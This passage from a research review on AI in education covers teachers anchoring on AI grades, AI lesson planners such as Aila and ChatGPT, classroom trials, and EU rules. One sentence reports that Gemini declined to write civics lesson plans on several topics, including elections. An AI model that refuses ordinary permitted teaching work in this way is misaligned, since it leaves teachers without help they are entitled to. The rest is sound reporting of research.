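| 95% confidence interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less fully if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjustment for differences between teachers, such as their subject and county, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%. Without adjustment, the increase was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the score was too generous, the label made no clear difference. That estimate is much less precise, although a combined analysis did find that the label had a larger effect on harsh scores than on generous ones.

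Teachers ended up further from the right score when the suggested 5 was too generous, whoever it came from. Some may dislike giving a 2. The experiment cannot separate this reluctance from the influence of the 5, because no group of teachers scored the work without a suggestion. It therefore measures the effect of the AI label well, but not the effect of seeing a score first.

The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technical skills highly. It had almost no effect on older teachers, science teachers or those with less education or technical confidence. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but schools have no reason to assume from these results that their most enthusiastic users of technology will be the best at catching its errors.

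Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the score was harsh or generous. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their score, so they may have been justifying that choice.

Teachers completed the survey online, in return for a 50-cent donation to charity, and judged one exercise by a student they didn't know. They might take more care over their own students' work, but they would have less time and no list of correct answers.

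Current models make the kind of error that the Greek teachers tended to leave uncorrected. *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that a team led by Cambridge University had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The models kept close to the middle of the scale. On average, they gave a few points less than examiners to essays that examiners had marked at 75, and a few points more to essays marked at 50. If university markers responded to AI scores as the Greek teachers did, the strongest students would lose the most marks.

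### How strongly a suggested score pulls

Measuring the pull of a suggestion requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. Psychologists call this pull anchoring. They often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − own first score) / (advised score − own first score)

Suppose a teacher would give an essay an 8, sees an AI score of 5 and settles on 6.5. The weight is (6.5 − 8) / (5 − 8), or 0.5, so the teacher moved halfway towards the AI's score. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

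There seems to be no comparable experiment with teachers, so the closest evidence comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task, this time seeing an AI's estimates. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

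The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but it also led them to replace a correct first estimate with a wrong one, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Statistically, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and this influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

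Giving some weight to advice is sensible because the average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either alone. The problem is giving good and bad advice the same weight. Teachers who mark thirty books in an evening are also under time pressure, though marking essays differs from counting cells.

### Whether explanations help teachers reject wrong scores

Explanations are a common remedy for over-reliance on AI, but they can make it worse. Suppose an AI scores 100 answers and gets 80 right, and a teacher accepts 70% of its scores, whether they are right or wrong. The teacher accepts 56 right scores and 14 wrong ones, and catches 6 errors. If a persuasive explanation beside each score raises acceptance to 90% for both, the teacher accepts 72 right scores and 18 wrong ones, and catches only 2 errors. A helpful explanation would raise acceptance of right scores and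 lower acceptance of wrong ones.

The reasons given for an AI score can help a teacher review it even if they don't accurately describe how the model reached it. A quotation that plainly contradicts the score will still alert the teacher to a possible error.

A registered experiment described in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) could settle part of the question. The plan was for about 1,500 teachers to grade short examples of student work. A third would see no AI score, a third would see only the score, and a third would see the same score with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI scores would be deliberately wrong, to test whether the reason helps teachers tell good advice from bad. The group without an AI score would also show how much the score itself influences teachers' grading, which the Greek experiment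 could not show.

A larger registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to compare 3,000 teachers working alone, using an untrained chatbot, or using an assistant trained to be fair or harsh. Neither registration includes results.

### Scoring before seeing the AI's score

If seeing an AI's score moves teachers' own scores towards it, one remedy is to have teachers score first. Human markers of Estonia's national school-leaving essay already work this way, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026). Two experts score each essay without seeing each other's marks, and the student receives the average. If their scores differ by more than 30%, a third expert reads the essay. This happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024.

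Most teachers have no colleague to mark every essay a second time, but an AI could. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) proposes using GPT as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies for review. The instructor marks every essay as usual and rechecks only those where their marks differ. This protects against the instructor's mistakes as well as the model's, but it saves no marking time.

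The opposite arrangement saves the most time. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's full-credit scores and having people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This suits a model that rarely gives undeserved full marks.

That is not true of every model. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that an AI gave handwritten university answers 0.68 marks more on average than the human marker did. About 95% of its marks were between 0.7 below and 2 above the human's. Generous errors in full-credit answers will be missed if nobody checks them. People would still review the lower scores, but the Greek results suggest they will accept harsh marks too readily. A department that uses this method should hide the AI's score from those reviewers and check a random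 sample of the full-credit answers.

Teachers with less time could score a sample first. Suppose a teacher has 120 answers and scores 20 of them before looking at the AI's scores. If the AI is wrong on 15% of answers, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one error. If it is wrong on 5%, the chance is 64%. The teacher can then decide whether to change the rubric, mark everything by hand or rely on the AI for the rest.

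### AI grading in real classes

The Washington state pilot shows how teachers use these tools outside an experiment. Over seven weeks, the 19 teachers used Colleague AI in 33 classes, and students submitted 936 pieces of work. In over three-quarters of the classes, the AI scored more than 80% of the submitted work. On average, 8.7% of students submitted work more than once.

Teachers generally liked the written comments more than the scores. A marine biology teacher had set an assessment out of 10 points, but the tool marked some students out of 20. An engineering teacher found that it deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. Still, only 57% of surveyed teachers found the comments clear and useful for teachers or students. Another 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. The survey had only 13 teachers, so 18% is two or three people.

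An English teacher reported that students asked whether a low grade was accurate because the feedback beside it was so positive. When a science teacher asked students whether the AI could grade all their work, they all said no because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions. The same teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than their own.

Tian and colleagues conclude that teachers used their discretion and did not treat the AI's output as final. The teachers' comments support this, but the published usage data don't include how often a teacher changed a score. The Greek teachers also used discretion but still left errors in place. The teachers in the pilot were volunteers, who may have been more open to AI than most teachers.

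*When LLMs Help* (2026) similarly found that university teaching assistants disagreed substantially with a model's grading decisions on mathematical proofs, but still found its feedback useful for work with major errors. A model can point out that a proof assumes what it should show, even if it deducts the wrong number of points.

A fair comparison also has to consider what students would get without AI. Swanson (2026), in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, describes coming back from two days of school trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. Swanson usually marked such work as done or not done, so nobody told students who had practised a method wrongly. Flawed AI comments that a teacher has quickly reviewed may be better than that, but they may not be better than the careful human marking that a final exam would otherwise get.

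A different problem arose with Swanson's own tool when a student thanked him for words he hadn't written. A teacher who sends AI comments without saying so takes credit for them, and the student may believe the teacher has read the work closely.

### What students think when they know how the grader works

Orgill and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 155 students in an American introductory computing course. Students explained in plain English what a piece of code does, and a grader built on GPT-4 marked their answers and gave feedback. The researchers told 74 students only that an AI was grading them. The other 81 read that the grader had been tested on real students' answers, was about as accurate as human graders, and judged overall meaning rather than particular words. They took a short quiz on this information, and each question also showed how accurate the grader had been on past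 answers.

Afterwards the students rated a list of statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

| Statement | With information | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I would like this grader to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| I would rather wait a week for a human's feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

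Students who received the information rated the grader as more accurate but were no more willing to have it grade their exams. The difference in accuracy ratings may be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on nine statements. If the information had affected none of them, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value this low, assuming independent answers. The higher rating may also only show that students remembered how accurate the grader was, since they had just read about its accuracy and answered quiz questions on it.

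Both groups were already fairly positive. Students on this course were used to automatic grading and could appeal to staff, which may explain why they were comfortable with it. Orgill and colleagues write that students preferred instant AI feedback to waiting a week for feedback from a person, but the average answer was almost exactly neutral. In open comments, some students wanted a person to check any score that counted.

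The accuracy figures could mislead students too. Orgill and colleagues aimed to test the grader on at least 20 past answers per question. If it got 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%. Accuracy figures should be given with the number of answers tested, as they were in this trial, but few students will know how to adjust for a small sample.

Readers can also value a comment less when they know an AI wrote it. In the Cambridge-led study, staff and students couldn't tell AI comments from human ones of the same length, but they approved of the AI comments less once they knew who had written them. Researchers can avoid this reaction in an experiment by hiding the source. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) did this in a bioinformatics course, where students didn't know whether a person or a model had graded them. Schools can't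 do this routinely, because students who found out would feel deceived, as many told the Cambridge-led team. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes students as "vehemently opposed" to academics using AI in marking.

### When a student challenges a grade

Appeals give a school a last chance to correct a score, and they often succeed even when people did the marking. In Estonia, 51% of the 69 essay appeals in 2023 raised the score, as did 60% of the 96 appeals in 2024. Only about 1% of students appealed, and those with a good case were probably the most likely to appeal, so these figures don't mean that half of all scores were too low.

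Appeals mainly correct marks that are too low, because students rarely complain about a mark that is too high. A grader that is 0.68 marks too generous would produce few complaints, and a school that judged it by appeals would think it was accurate. Its errors would still affect other students if places on a course depended on rank.

A teacher who rereads an essay on appeal after seeing the AI's harsh score may again leave part of the error in place. The school could give the essay to someone who hasn't seen the score, as Estonia does for the first two readings. If the AI's reasons cite passages in the essay, the student can also point to what the AI overlooked.

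Tools that answer students directly often offer a weaker remedy for mistakes. Orgill and colleagues told the 81 students who received information about the grader that it was occasionally wrong and that they could reword an answer marked incorrect. This is quick and fine for practice. But a student whose first answer was right learns only to reword it until the grader accepts it, and the teacher never hears about the grader's mistake.

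### What teachers and students want to control

The educators Harvey and colleagues interviewed wanted more influence over AI tools well before grading. Many said their school or district chose the tools without asking them, and some felt restricted by the lack of clear guidance. Others spent their own time checking whether products worked. None of the six providers raised lost autonomy or extra workload as a harm. Most of the educators already viewed language models positively, so general hostility to AI doesn't explain these complaints. But the interviews are nearly three years old, and some districts will have changed their procedures since.

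Greek teachers also wanted the final say on grades because of students' circumstances, such as illness, learning difficulties or abuse at home. About three-quarters of their written comments expressing reservations about AI grading concerned these circumstances. Teachers may rightly take them into account, but the freedom to change scores also allows favouritism. If teachers note why they changed a score, the school can check whether they apply those reasons evenly.

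Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, showed 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany the same eight illustrated stories about AI learning software. The stories covered choosing tasks, giving hints, sharing data and forming groups, but not grading. In half of them the student made the decision, and in the other half the AI did.

Students and teachers agreed that AI could misjudge what a student knows and couldn't see moods or friendships. Both wanted teachers to be able to change its decisions. They also agreed that some students would pick easy tasks if they could choose freely. Their views differed on other points.

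| Topic | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom students trust | Their teachers more than AI | Many feared that students would trust AI more |
| Learning data | Share it only with their own teacher, and know what is shared | Need access to it, and should not leave the choice to students |
| Group work | Being with people they get along with | Making sure that everyone contributes |
| Contact in class | Did not raise it as a concern | Feared that screens would replace conversation |

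Because of this mismatch over trust, a teacher who believes that students prefer the computer's verdict may step back just when students want a person to look at their work. Teachers also disagreed about how open to be with students about monitoring. Some thought that students would accept it if someone explained it, while one suggested that a student might feel less pressure if he didn't know that the software was alerting the teacher. Hiding the alerts would conflict with the students' wish to know who sees their data.

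The sample is small, and most participants had probably never used such software in class, so they were reacting to stories. Having "a human in charge" is only reassuring if students trust that human. One student, for example, rarely communicated with a teacher they disliked.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Karjus and colleagues explain that these systems must meet strict requirements on risk management, data, transparency, documentation and human oversight. Under the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Karjus and colleagues conclude that national exam systems in the EU cannot leave important grades entirely to a machine, and that teachers or trained assessors must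 stay responsible for the final scores.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so schools and suppliers need to check which date is in force.

Ofqual regulates qualifications in England, so its rule against using AI as the only marker doesn't cover a teacher who uses a chatbot to mark weekly homework. The EU definition is broader because it depends on what the system is for, and a homework grader, like an exam grader, evaluates learning outcomes.

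Both rules rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. A marker who glances at a score and confirms it may satisfy a rule that asks only for human involvement, but the Greek experiment suggests such a marker would miss errors. A school or exam board could test its oversight by adding some deliberately wrong scores to the markers' queue and counting how many they correct. It would have to remove the planted scores before students saw them.

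A tool that only rates lesson materials probably falls outside the EU's high-risk category for education, which covers systems that evaluate what students have learned, decide on admission or assign people to educational paths. An AI that checks a publisher's unit on floating and sinking, for example, does none of these things. Its classification could change if it also marks the unit's quiz or uses students' results to choose their next lesson.

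Tools that rate teachers are a separate case because the Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A tool that comments privately on a recorded lesson might fall outside this category, but one that sends ratings to the head teacher for an appraisal probably would not.

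## Making lesson materials with AI

When AI drafts a lesson, the teacher has to judge the draft, and how carefully they do so probably depends on how the tool works. Some tools return a whole lesson after one request. Others build it in steps, and the teacher finalizes each part before the tool generates the next.

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a history lesson for eight-year-olds on why the Romans built Hadrian's Wall. In under a minute, it returns an objective, a starter question, four activities, a quiz and some homework. The objective is for pupils to describe the wall, which this class did last week. All the activities follow from that objective, so the teacher must rewrite most of the lesson or teach something the class already knows. With stepwise drafting, the teacher sees the objective first and can change "describe" to "explain why" before the chatbot writes the activities.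 This requires more decisions early on but reduces rewriting.

Teachers seem more likely to ask AI for a lesson plan in a single request than to revise it with further prompts. In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) asked ten history teachers what they would type to get a lesson plan. Most wrote one broad sentence, and only two said they would follow it with a second prompt to revise the plan.

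### What a single request produces

In August 2024, Trust and colleagues asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for lesson plans on the 53 standards of the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They used the tools as they expected a busy teacher would, asking once for a lesson plan and once for a "highly interactive" one for each standard, and keeping the first answer. Gemini declined several topics, including elections. They collected 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

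They sorted the activities with Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used scale of thinking skills that runs from recalling facts to producing something new.

| Level | Example from the AI plans | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Say what you know about elections, then listen to a presentation | 45% |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 21% |
| Apply | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 24% |
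| Analyse | Examine how political cartoons portray civic and private life | 4% |
| Evaluate | Judge from primary sources how far Native Americans influenced US government | 1% |
| Create | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional protections | 4% |

The more demanding tasks were often in the homework and extension activities, the part of the plan that a teacher is most likely to drop. By the published counts, 25% of these activities reached the top three levels, compared with 7% of classroom activities. The coding rule exaggerates this gap, because an extension section often lists several tasks and Trust and colleagues gave the whole section the level of its most demanding one.

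Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. In Gemini's plans, the share of "remember" activities fell from 61% to 43%, but the share of "create" activities also fell, from 9% to 8%. The plans were formulaic too. The chatbots used much the same sequence for lessons on the three branches of government and on political protest, and Gemini had students invent a hypothetical scenario in 15 different plans. If teachers all used such plans without revising them, their classes would share the plans' weaknesses, much as schools that use the same AI rater share its mistakes.

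Trust and colleagues also looked for content about groups that civics lessons often leave out. They used a four-level scale by the education scholar James Banks, which starts with naming a few famous people and ends with students acting on a social problem. Of the activities, 94% had no such content, and nearly all the rest added a person or event to an otherwise conventional lesson. For example, one ChatGPT plan on protest listed the 1963 March on Washington and the 2019 Hong Kong protests as case studies but gave no guidance on exploring them from the participants' points of view. One activity reached the third level, and none reached the fourth.

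The figures on thinking skills are hard to interpret because Trust and colleagues did not code any lessons by teachers, which might not have done much better. Research that they cite found that first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level, and that materials from Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace, are often of low to moderate quality. Their method also gives a two-minute opening question the same weight as a half-hour debate. In addition, students who are new to a topic such as Shays' Rebellion need some facts before they can evaluate it.

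The standards only partly explain the shortage of multicultural content. Many do not call for it, but even the plans on the expansion of civil rights almost never went beyond adding a person or an event. All three models are now old, and a current model would probably write a better plan from the same sentence, but it would still have no information about what the class did last week.

### Drafting in steps with Aila

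Aila, whose quizzes Oak National Academy checks with an automatic rater, drafts lessons in steps. The teacher first chooses a year group, subject and topic, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Aila then suggests a learning objective based on England's National Curriculum, followed by activities. The teacher refines the plan with Aila or offline, and can add or remove content, lower the reading age or change the context to suit their school. Oak National Academy promises fully editable downloads in *AI experiments*.

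Aila also differs from a general chatbot in where its content comes from. According to Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official record on the UK government's website, when a teacher asks for a lesson, software searches Oak's library for similar lessons and shows them to the teacher. The model receives the retrieved text along with the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It can then build on explanations that subject specialists have already written, as well as on what it learned in training. The record lists the model as GPT-4o.

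Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* tells teachers that Aila draws on its underlying model as well as the Oak materials it retrieves, and recommends carefully checking topics that change quickly. A lead practitioner who took part in Oak's research had "faith" in Aila because it pulls from Oak's materials. Someone with that faith may read less carefully, even when a passage came from the model. Oak could reduce this risk by marking which passages come from a reviewed lesson.

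*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes four safeguards that Oak added to Aila: instructions in the prompt, software that detects threats in what users type, a separate AI agent that moderates content, and the teacher. The first three mainly keep out harmful material, and only the teacher can tell whether a lesson suits the class.

*Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reports claims that Oak developed Aila using, without permission, copyrighted resources that publishers had supplied during the pandemic. Oak replies that the Publishers' Association has not identified specific materials.

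### Planning time in two English trials

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, has funded two on AI in lesson preparation. The first tested ChatGPT, along with an online guide to using it, with 259 science teachers. The second tested Aila with primary teachers, and its results came out in October 2026. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated both.

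| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Ages 11 to 14, science | Ages 7 to 11, all subjects |
| Teachers and schools | 259 in 68 | 464 in 108 |
| Term | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
| What the comparison group could use | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly preparation, tool group | 56.2 minutes | About 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly preparation, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | About 3 hours 19 minutes |
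| Saving | 25 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |

Neither tool appeared to lower the quality of the materials. For the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, an expert panel reviewed lesson resources without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT. In the Aila trial, independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse. The foundation gives both trials a "high" security rating, meaning it is highly confident in the results.

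The 31% and the 24% measure different things, because the ChatGPT figure is a saving over working without generative AI, whereas Aila's is a saving over whatever else teachers chose, including ChatGPT. That makes Aila's figure more impressive, but the trial's rules also favoured Aila. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, the researchers asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. Teachers in the Aila group could still get Oak's content through Aila, but the comparison group could not. Some of the 49 minutes saved may therefore come from access to a good library rather than from AI.

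The average teacher might also save less time than the trial suggests. According to NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (2025), the trial was open only to teachers who planned some resources from scratch and did not already use Aila regularly.

In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the tool at least once, but the group used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and use declined over the ten weeks. ChatGPT use had also declined during the earlier trial. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, attribute the entire saving to that 7% of lessons.

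If a teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is about 1.75 lessons, so Aila would have to save roughly 28 minutes on each to produce the saving. The comparison group spent 199 minutes a week on preparation, or about 8 minutes a lesson, so Aila could save 28 minutes only on lessons that would otherwise have taken several times longer than usual to prepare. This is plausible, because Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, and primary teachers often adapt plans they already have. But teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so some of the saving may reflect how they filled in the diaries.

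Teachers who used Aila more also saved more time. This could be because Aila saves time on every lesson planned with it, or because the teachers with the most planning to do from scratch used it most. The benefits were greatest for teachers who were newer, less confident about their subject or teaching methods, or more confident with technology. Many teachers preferred other AI tools.

Teachers who save preparation time do not always work fewer hours. Kenney reported in August that half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had increased their workload.

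Neither trial compared a single request with stepwise drafting, so the results do not show whether Aila's design is better. They also do not show what happened to pupils. Reviewers can judge a worksheet by reading it, but not how a teacher explains it or whether a class finds the lesson dull.

### Students of teachers with an AI assistant

A trial in Turkey did measure the effect on students, and its results were worse. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft released in June 2026, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers in a chain of private middle and high schools to receive an AI assistant or carry on as usual. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students took part for ten weeks in spring 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o, and its developers had adapted it to Turkey's national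 curriculum. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, adds that some teachers received weekly reminders with statistics on their own use.

Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the work for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The drop was larger among students of teachers who already used AI heavily, so teachers' experience with AI apparently did not prevent it.

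Average exam results did not change, but Kirschner reports that among students of lower-performing teachers, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Falls of that size would move the middle student to about the 45th and 43rd percentiles respectively. The exams were standardised and external, so teachers' marking can't explain the fall in achievement. Students of stronger teachers suffered no reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

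The random assignment is good evidence that offering this assistant to these teachers lowered motivation, but much weaker evidence about why. Sungu and colleagues did not observe classrooms or analyse the materials that teachers made, so nobody knows whether the lessons contained errors, lacked variety or sounded unlike the teacher.

The control group was also free to use other AI tools. Sungu told Barshay that the findings might therefore understate the risks of relying heavily on AI-made materials. That is right if AI materials harm students whichever tool produced them, because both groups would have suffered some of the harm. But this assistant may instead have been worse than the tools that control teachers found for themselves, in which case the trial would be weak evidence about AI in general.

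The result for weaker teachers has two further problems. The researchers identified these teachers by their students' earlier marks, but a class can have low marks because its students started the year behind. The finding may therefore partly reflect students' greater need for material that fits them, rather than their teacher's skill. Kirschner also mentions a ceiling effect in the exams, meaning that many students scored near the top. In strong classes, such an exam can hide both harm and benefit, so the gap between the effects on stronger and weaker teachers' classes could differ on a harder exam.

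The Turkish and English results are compatible. In England, newer and less confident teachers saved the most time with Aila. Less confident teachers are not necessarily weaker, but the two groups probably overlap. The teachers who save the most time with AI could therefore include those whose students lose the most, and a trial that records only time and the quality of the materials on paper would miss this.

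### Whether revision makes the difference

Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft and adapt it, while weaker ones use it unchanged. Usage records are consistent with this. According to Kirschner, about two-thirds of conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and far fewer were about students' misconceptions or adapting work for different students. The median conversation contained two teacher prompts.

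Teachers who sent only two prompts may still have revised the material, since the chat log looks the same whether a teacher rewrites half a worksheet in a word processor or prints it unread. The researchers did not have the finished materials, so they could not tell these cases apart or compare how much strong and weak teachers revised. Sungu's explanation is therefore still a hypothesis.

If revision does matter, there are at least three possible reasons, and they would call for different tools. Revision may remove mistakes and fit the lesson to the class, in which case a skilled colleague could do it for the teacher. In Kirschner's view, teachers come to understand what they are about to teach by choosing examples, ordering explanations and anticipating misconceptions. A colleague's corrections would then not help much, because the teacher would still have skipped that thinking. Sungu's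 reason is that AI-made material makes teachers lose their "personal voice" and makes classes more uniform. In that case, a teacher might only need to add their own examples and stories to a sound plan.

Measuring only the time saved makes skipping revision look like a success. Suppose a worksheet takes 40 minutes to write by hand, while an AI draft takes 5 minutes to produce and 15 to check and adapt. A careful teacher saves 20 minutes, but one who hands out the draft unread saves 35. Sometimes revision takes up all the time saved. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes how Sungu uses AI to build games and polls for university classes, but often has to spend as long fixing examples and numbers that make no sense as he saved.

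Teachers' first impressions of AI may also be too favourable. PsyPost's *Teachers who leverage AI for guidance and lesson plans feel more effective* describes a study of teachers who were all new to generative AI. In the Turkish trial, teachers with more previous experience of AI became more pessimistic about whether it helps students learn, while those with less became more optimistic.

An experiment with no teacher in the process suggests that splitting the work into steps is not enough by itself. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write activities for ten mathematics and science objectives in three ways. The first was a single simple prompt, and the second was a chain of AI agents that worked out what students had to learn, chose a teaching method, wrote the activity and checked it. In the third, three agents with different teaching philosophies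 drafted activities and commented on each other's, and another agent picked the best.

| Method | Average score from 20 teachers (out of 11) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 9.55 | 25 seconds |
| Chain of agents | 9.05 | 77 seconds |
| Agents in discussion | 10.05 | 272 seconds |

The differences in total score were small enough to be due to chance, although the teachers' written comments clearly favoured the discussion method. The chain of agents took three times as long as the single prompt and scored slightly lower. So if stepwise drafting with a teacher helps, the teacher's decisions are more likely to be the reason than the number of steps.

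A direct test of stepwise drafting against a single request would give two groups of teachers the same model, then collect their materials, observe lessons and test students. The next trial in England comes closer to this than earlier ones did. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, from February 2027, college departments will either receive short guidance on using Copilot or carry on as usual. Teachers will keep diaries, about half will share their materials, and researchers may observe some lessons. The trial will compare planning time and the quality of materials, but not students' results.

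### Tools that make revision easier

Teachers can only correct changes they notice. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) examines how a teacher's intention can get lost in a tool that works in several stages. The paper's system, Studio, turns a teacher's written description into a learning app. It expands the description into a detailed specification, plans and generates the app, runs automatic checks and holds the result for review. A teacher might ask for an app that questions students without ever giving them the answer. Every stage has to preserve that condition, and a model trained on many ordinary quiz apps may produce a quiz instead without telling the teacher.

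Kadir and colleagues followed six attempts from three user accounts during a three-hour workshop for educators in mid-2026. The expanded specifications added sensible rules that the teachers had not written, such as requiring an administrator to review the app before others could use it. But later stages sometimes made a distinctive way of learning more generic. Two drafts passed the automatic checks on packaging and security even though it was unclear whether they matched what the teacher had described. Four attempts, all from one account, produced nothing usable, and the error messages used internal terms that did not help the teacher work out what to revise.

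Six attempts are too few to show how common these failures are, and no one used the apps in a class. But the same thing can happen to a lesson plan when the objective asks students to "explain why" and the quiz only asks them to "describe". Kadir and colleagues recommend that a tool show which stage made each important change, state exactly what each check covers, and describe problems in terms that a teacher can act on. They also point to earlier tools with some of these features. Pail, a programming assistant, records the requirements that the user confirmed and the design decisions that the model introduced. SimStep, a tool for building educational simulations, lets teachers edit an outline of the task as well as the finished product.

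An AI lesson planner could use these ideas fairly easily. It could highlight the parts of a plan that the teacher didn't specify, so that a teacher with five minutes knows what to check. If it shows a tick to mean "no harmful content found", it should label the tick with those words, because teachers may otherwise take it as a judgement of the teaching.

Stepwise tools can also lead teachers to accept suggestions too readily. The Greek teachers who saw a wrong score corrected only part of the error, and a suggested learning objective may influence teachers in the same way. A planning tool could prompt teachers to enter their own objective before it shows one, and leave a gap in each explanation for an example from their class. Nobody seems to have tested whether either feature improves lessons.

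Each of these features takes teachers time, and they can always switch to a chatbot that has none of them. Oak National Academy states in *AI in education* that it wants Aila to prompt reflection and not automate professional judgement. Many teachers in the trial adapted what Aila gave them, but fewer than one in five felt that it had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching, and teachers were using it less by the end of the ten weeks. A planner that teachers open for one lesson in fourteen can't do much for the rest, so a small prompt to revise inside a tool they already use every day might achieve more than a better-designed tool they rarely open.

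## What teachers learn from AI feedback

Feedback could help teachers more than a planning tool, which helps with one lesson at a time. A teacher who learns to see why an activity failed can use that knowledge in later lessons. Until recently, a coach or head teacher had to watch a lesson to give feedback on it. Software can now produce some of this feedback from a recording within a day or so. Randomised trials show that the software's feedback changes how teachers ask questions, but there is little evidence yet that students learn more as a result.

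### From noticing to a changed lesson

Suppose a science teacher asks, "Does everyone understand why the ice melted?" Several students nod, and the teacher thinks the class is following. That evening the teacher reads an AI comment pointing out that students could answer the question with a yes, and sees in the transcript that no student explained anything. The next day the teacher asks, "What made the ice melt?" Two students answer that the cold came out of the ice, a misconception the teacher had not noticed the day before.

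A teacher can learn from AI feedback by noticing something in the lesson, comparing their own reading of it with the AI's, revising a question and trying it in class. If the teacher adopts a suggested question without rereading the transcript, the next lesson may go better, but the teacher won't have learned to spot the problem alone. Trying the change in class also matters because the AI's comment may be wrong.

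Reflective practice is the idea that professionals learn by examining their own work. Donald Schön developed it in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), which distinguishes reflection-in-action, thinking about the work while doing it, from reflection-on-action, thinking about it afterwards. Feedback on a recording supports reflection-on-action, but teachers still have to respond without it when a student says something unexpected in a lesson.

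In *Reform by the Book* (1996), Deborah Ball and David Cohen argued for lesson materials that teach the teacher as well as the students. Researchers now call such materials educative. An educative unit on floating and sinking might warn that many students think all heavy things sink, and explain why the experiment comes before the explanation. An AI rating could also teach teachers by giving reasons for its suggestions. "Move the experiment to the start" improves one unit, but adding "because students who already know the answer have little reason to study the results" gives the teacher a principle to apply to the next one. The studies of AI lesson ratings tested whether experts agreed with the ratings, not whether teachers learned from them.

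### Trials of feedback on classroom talk

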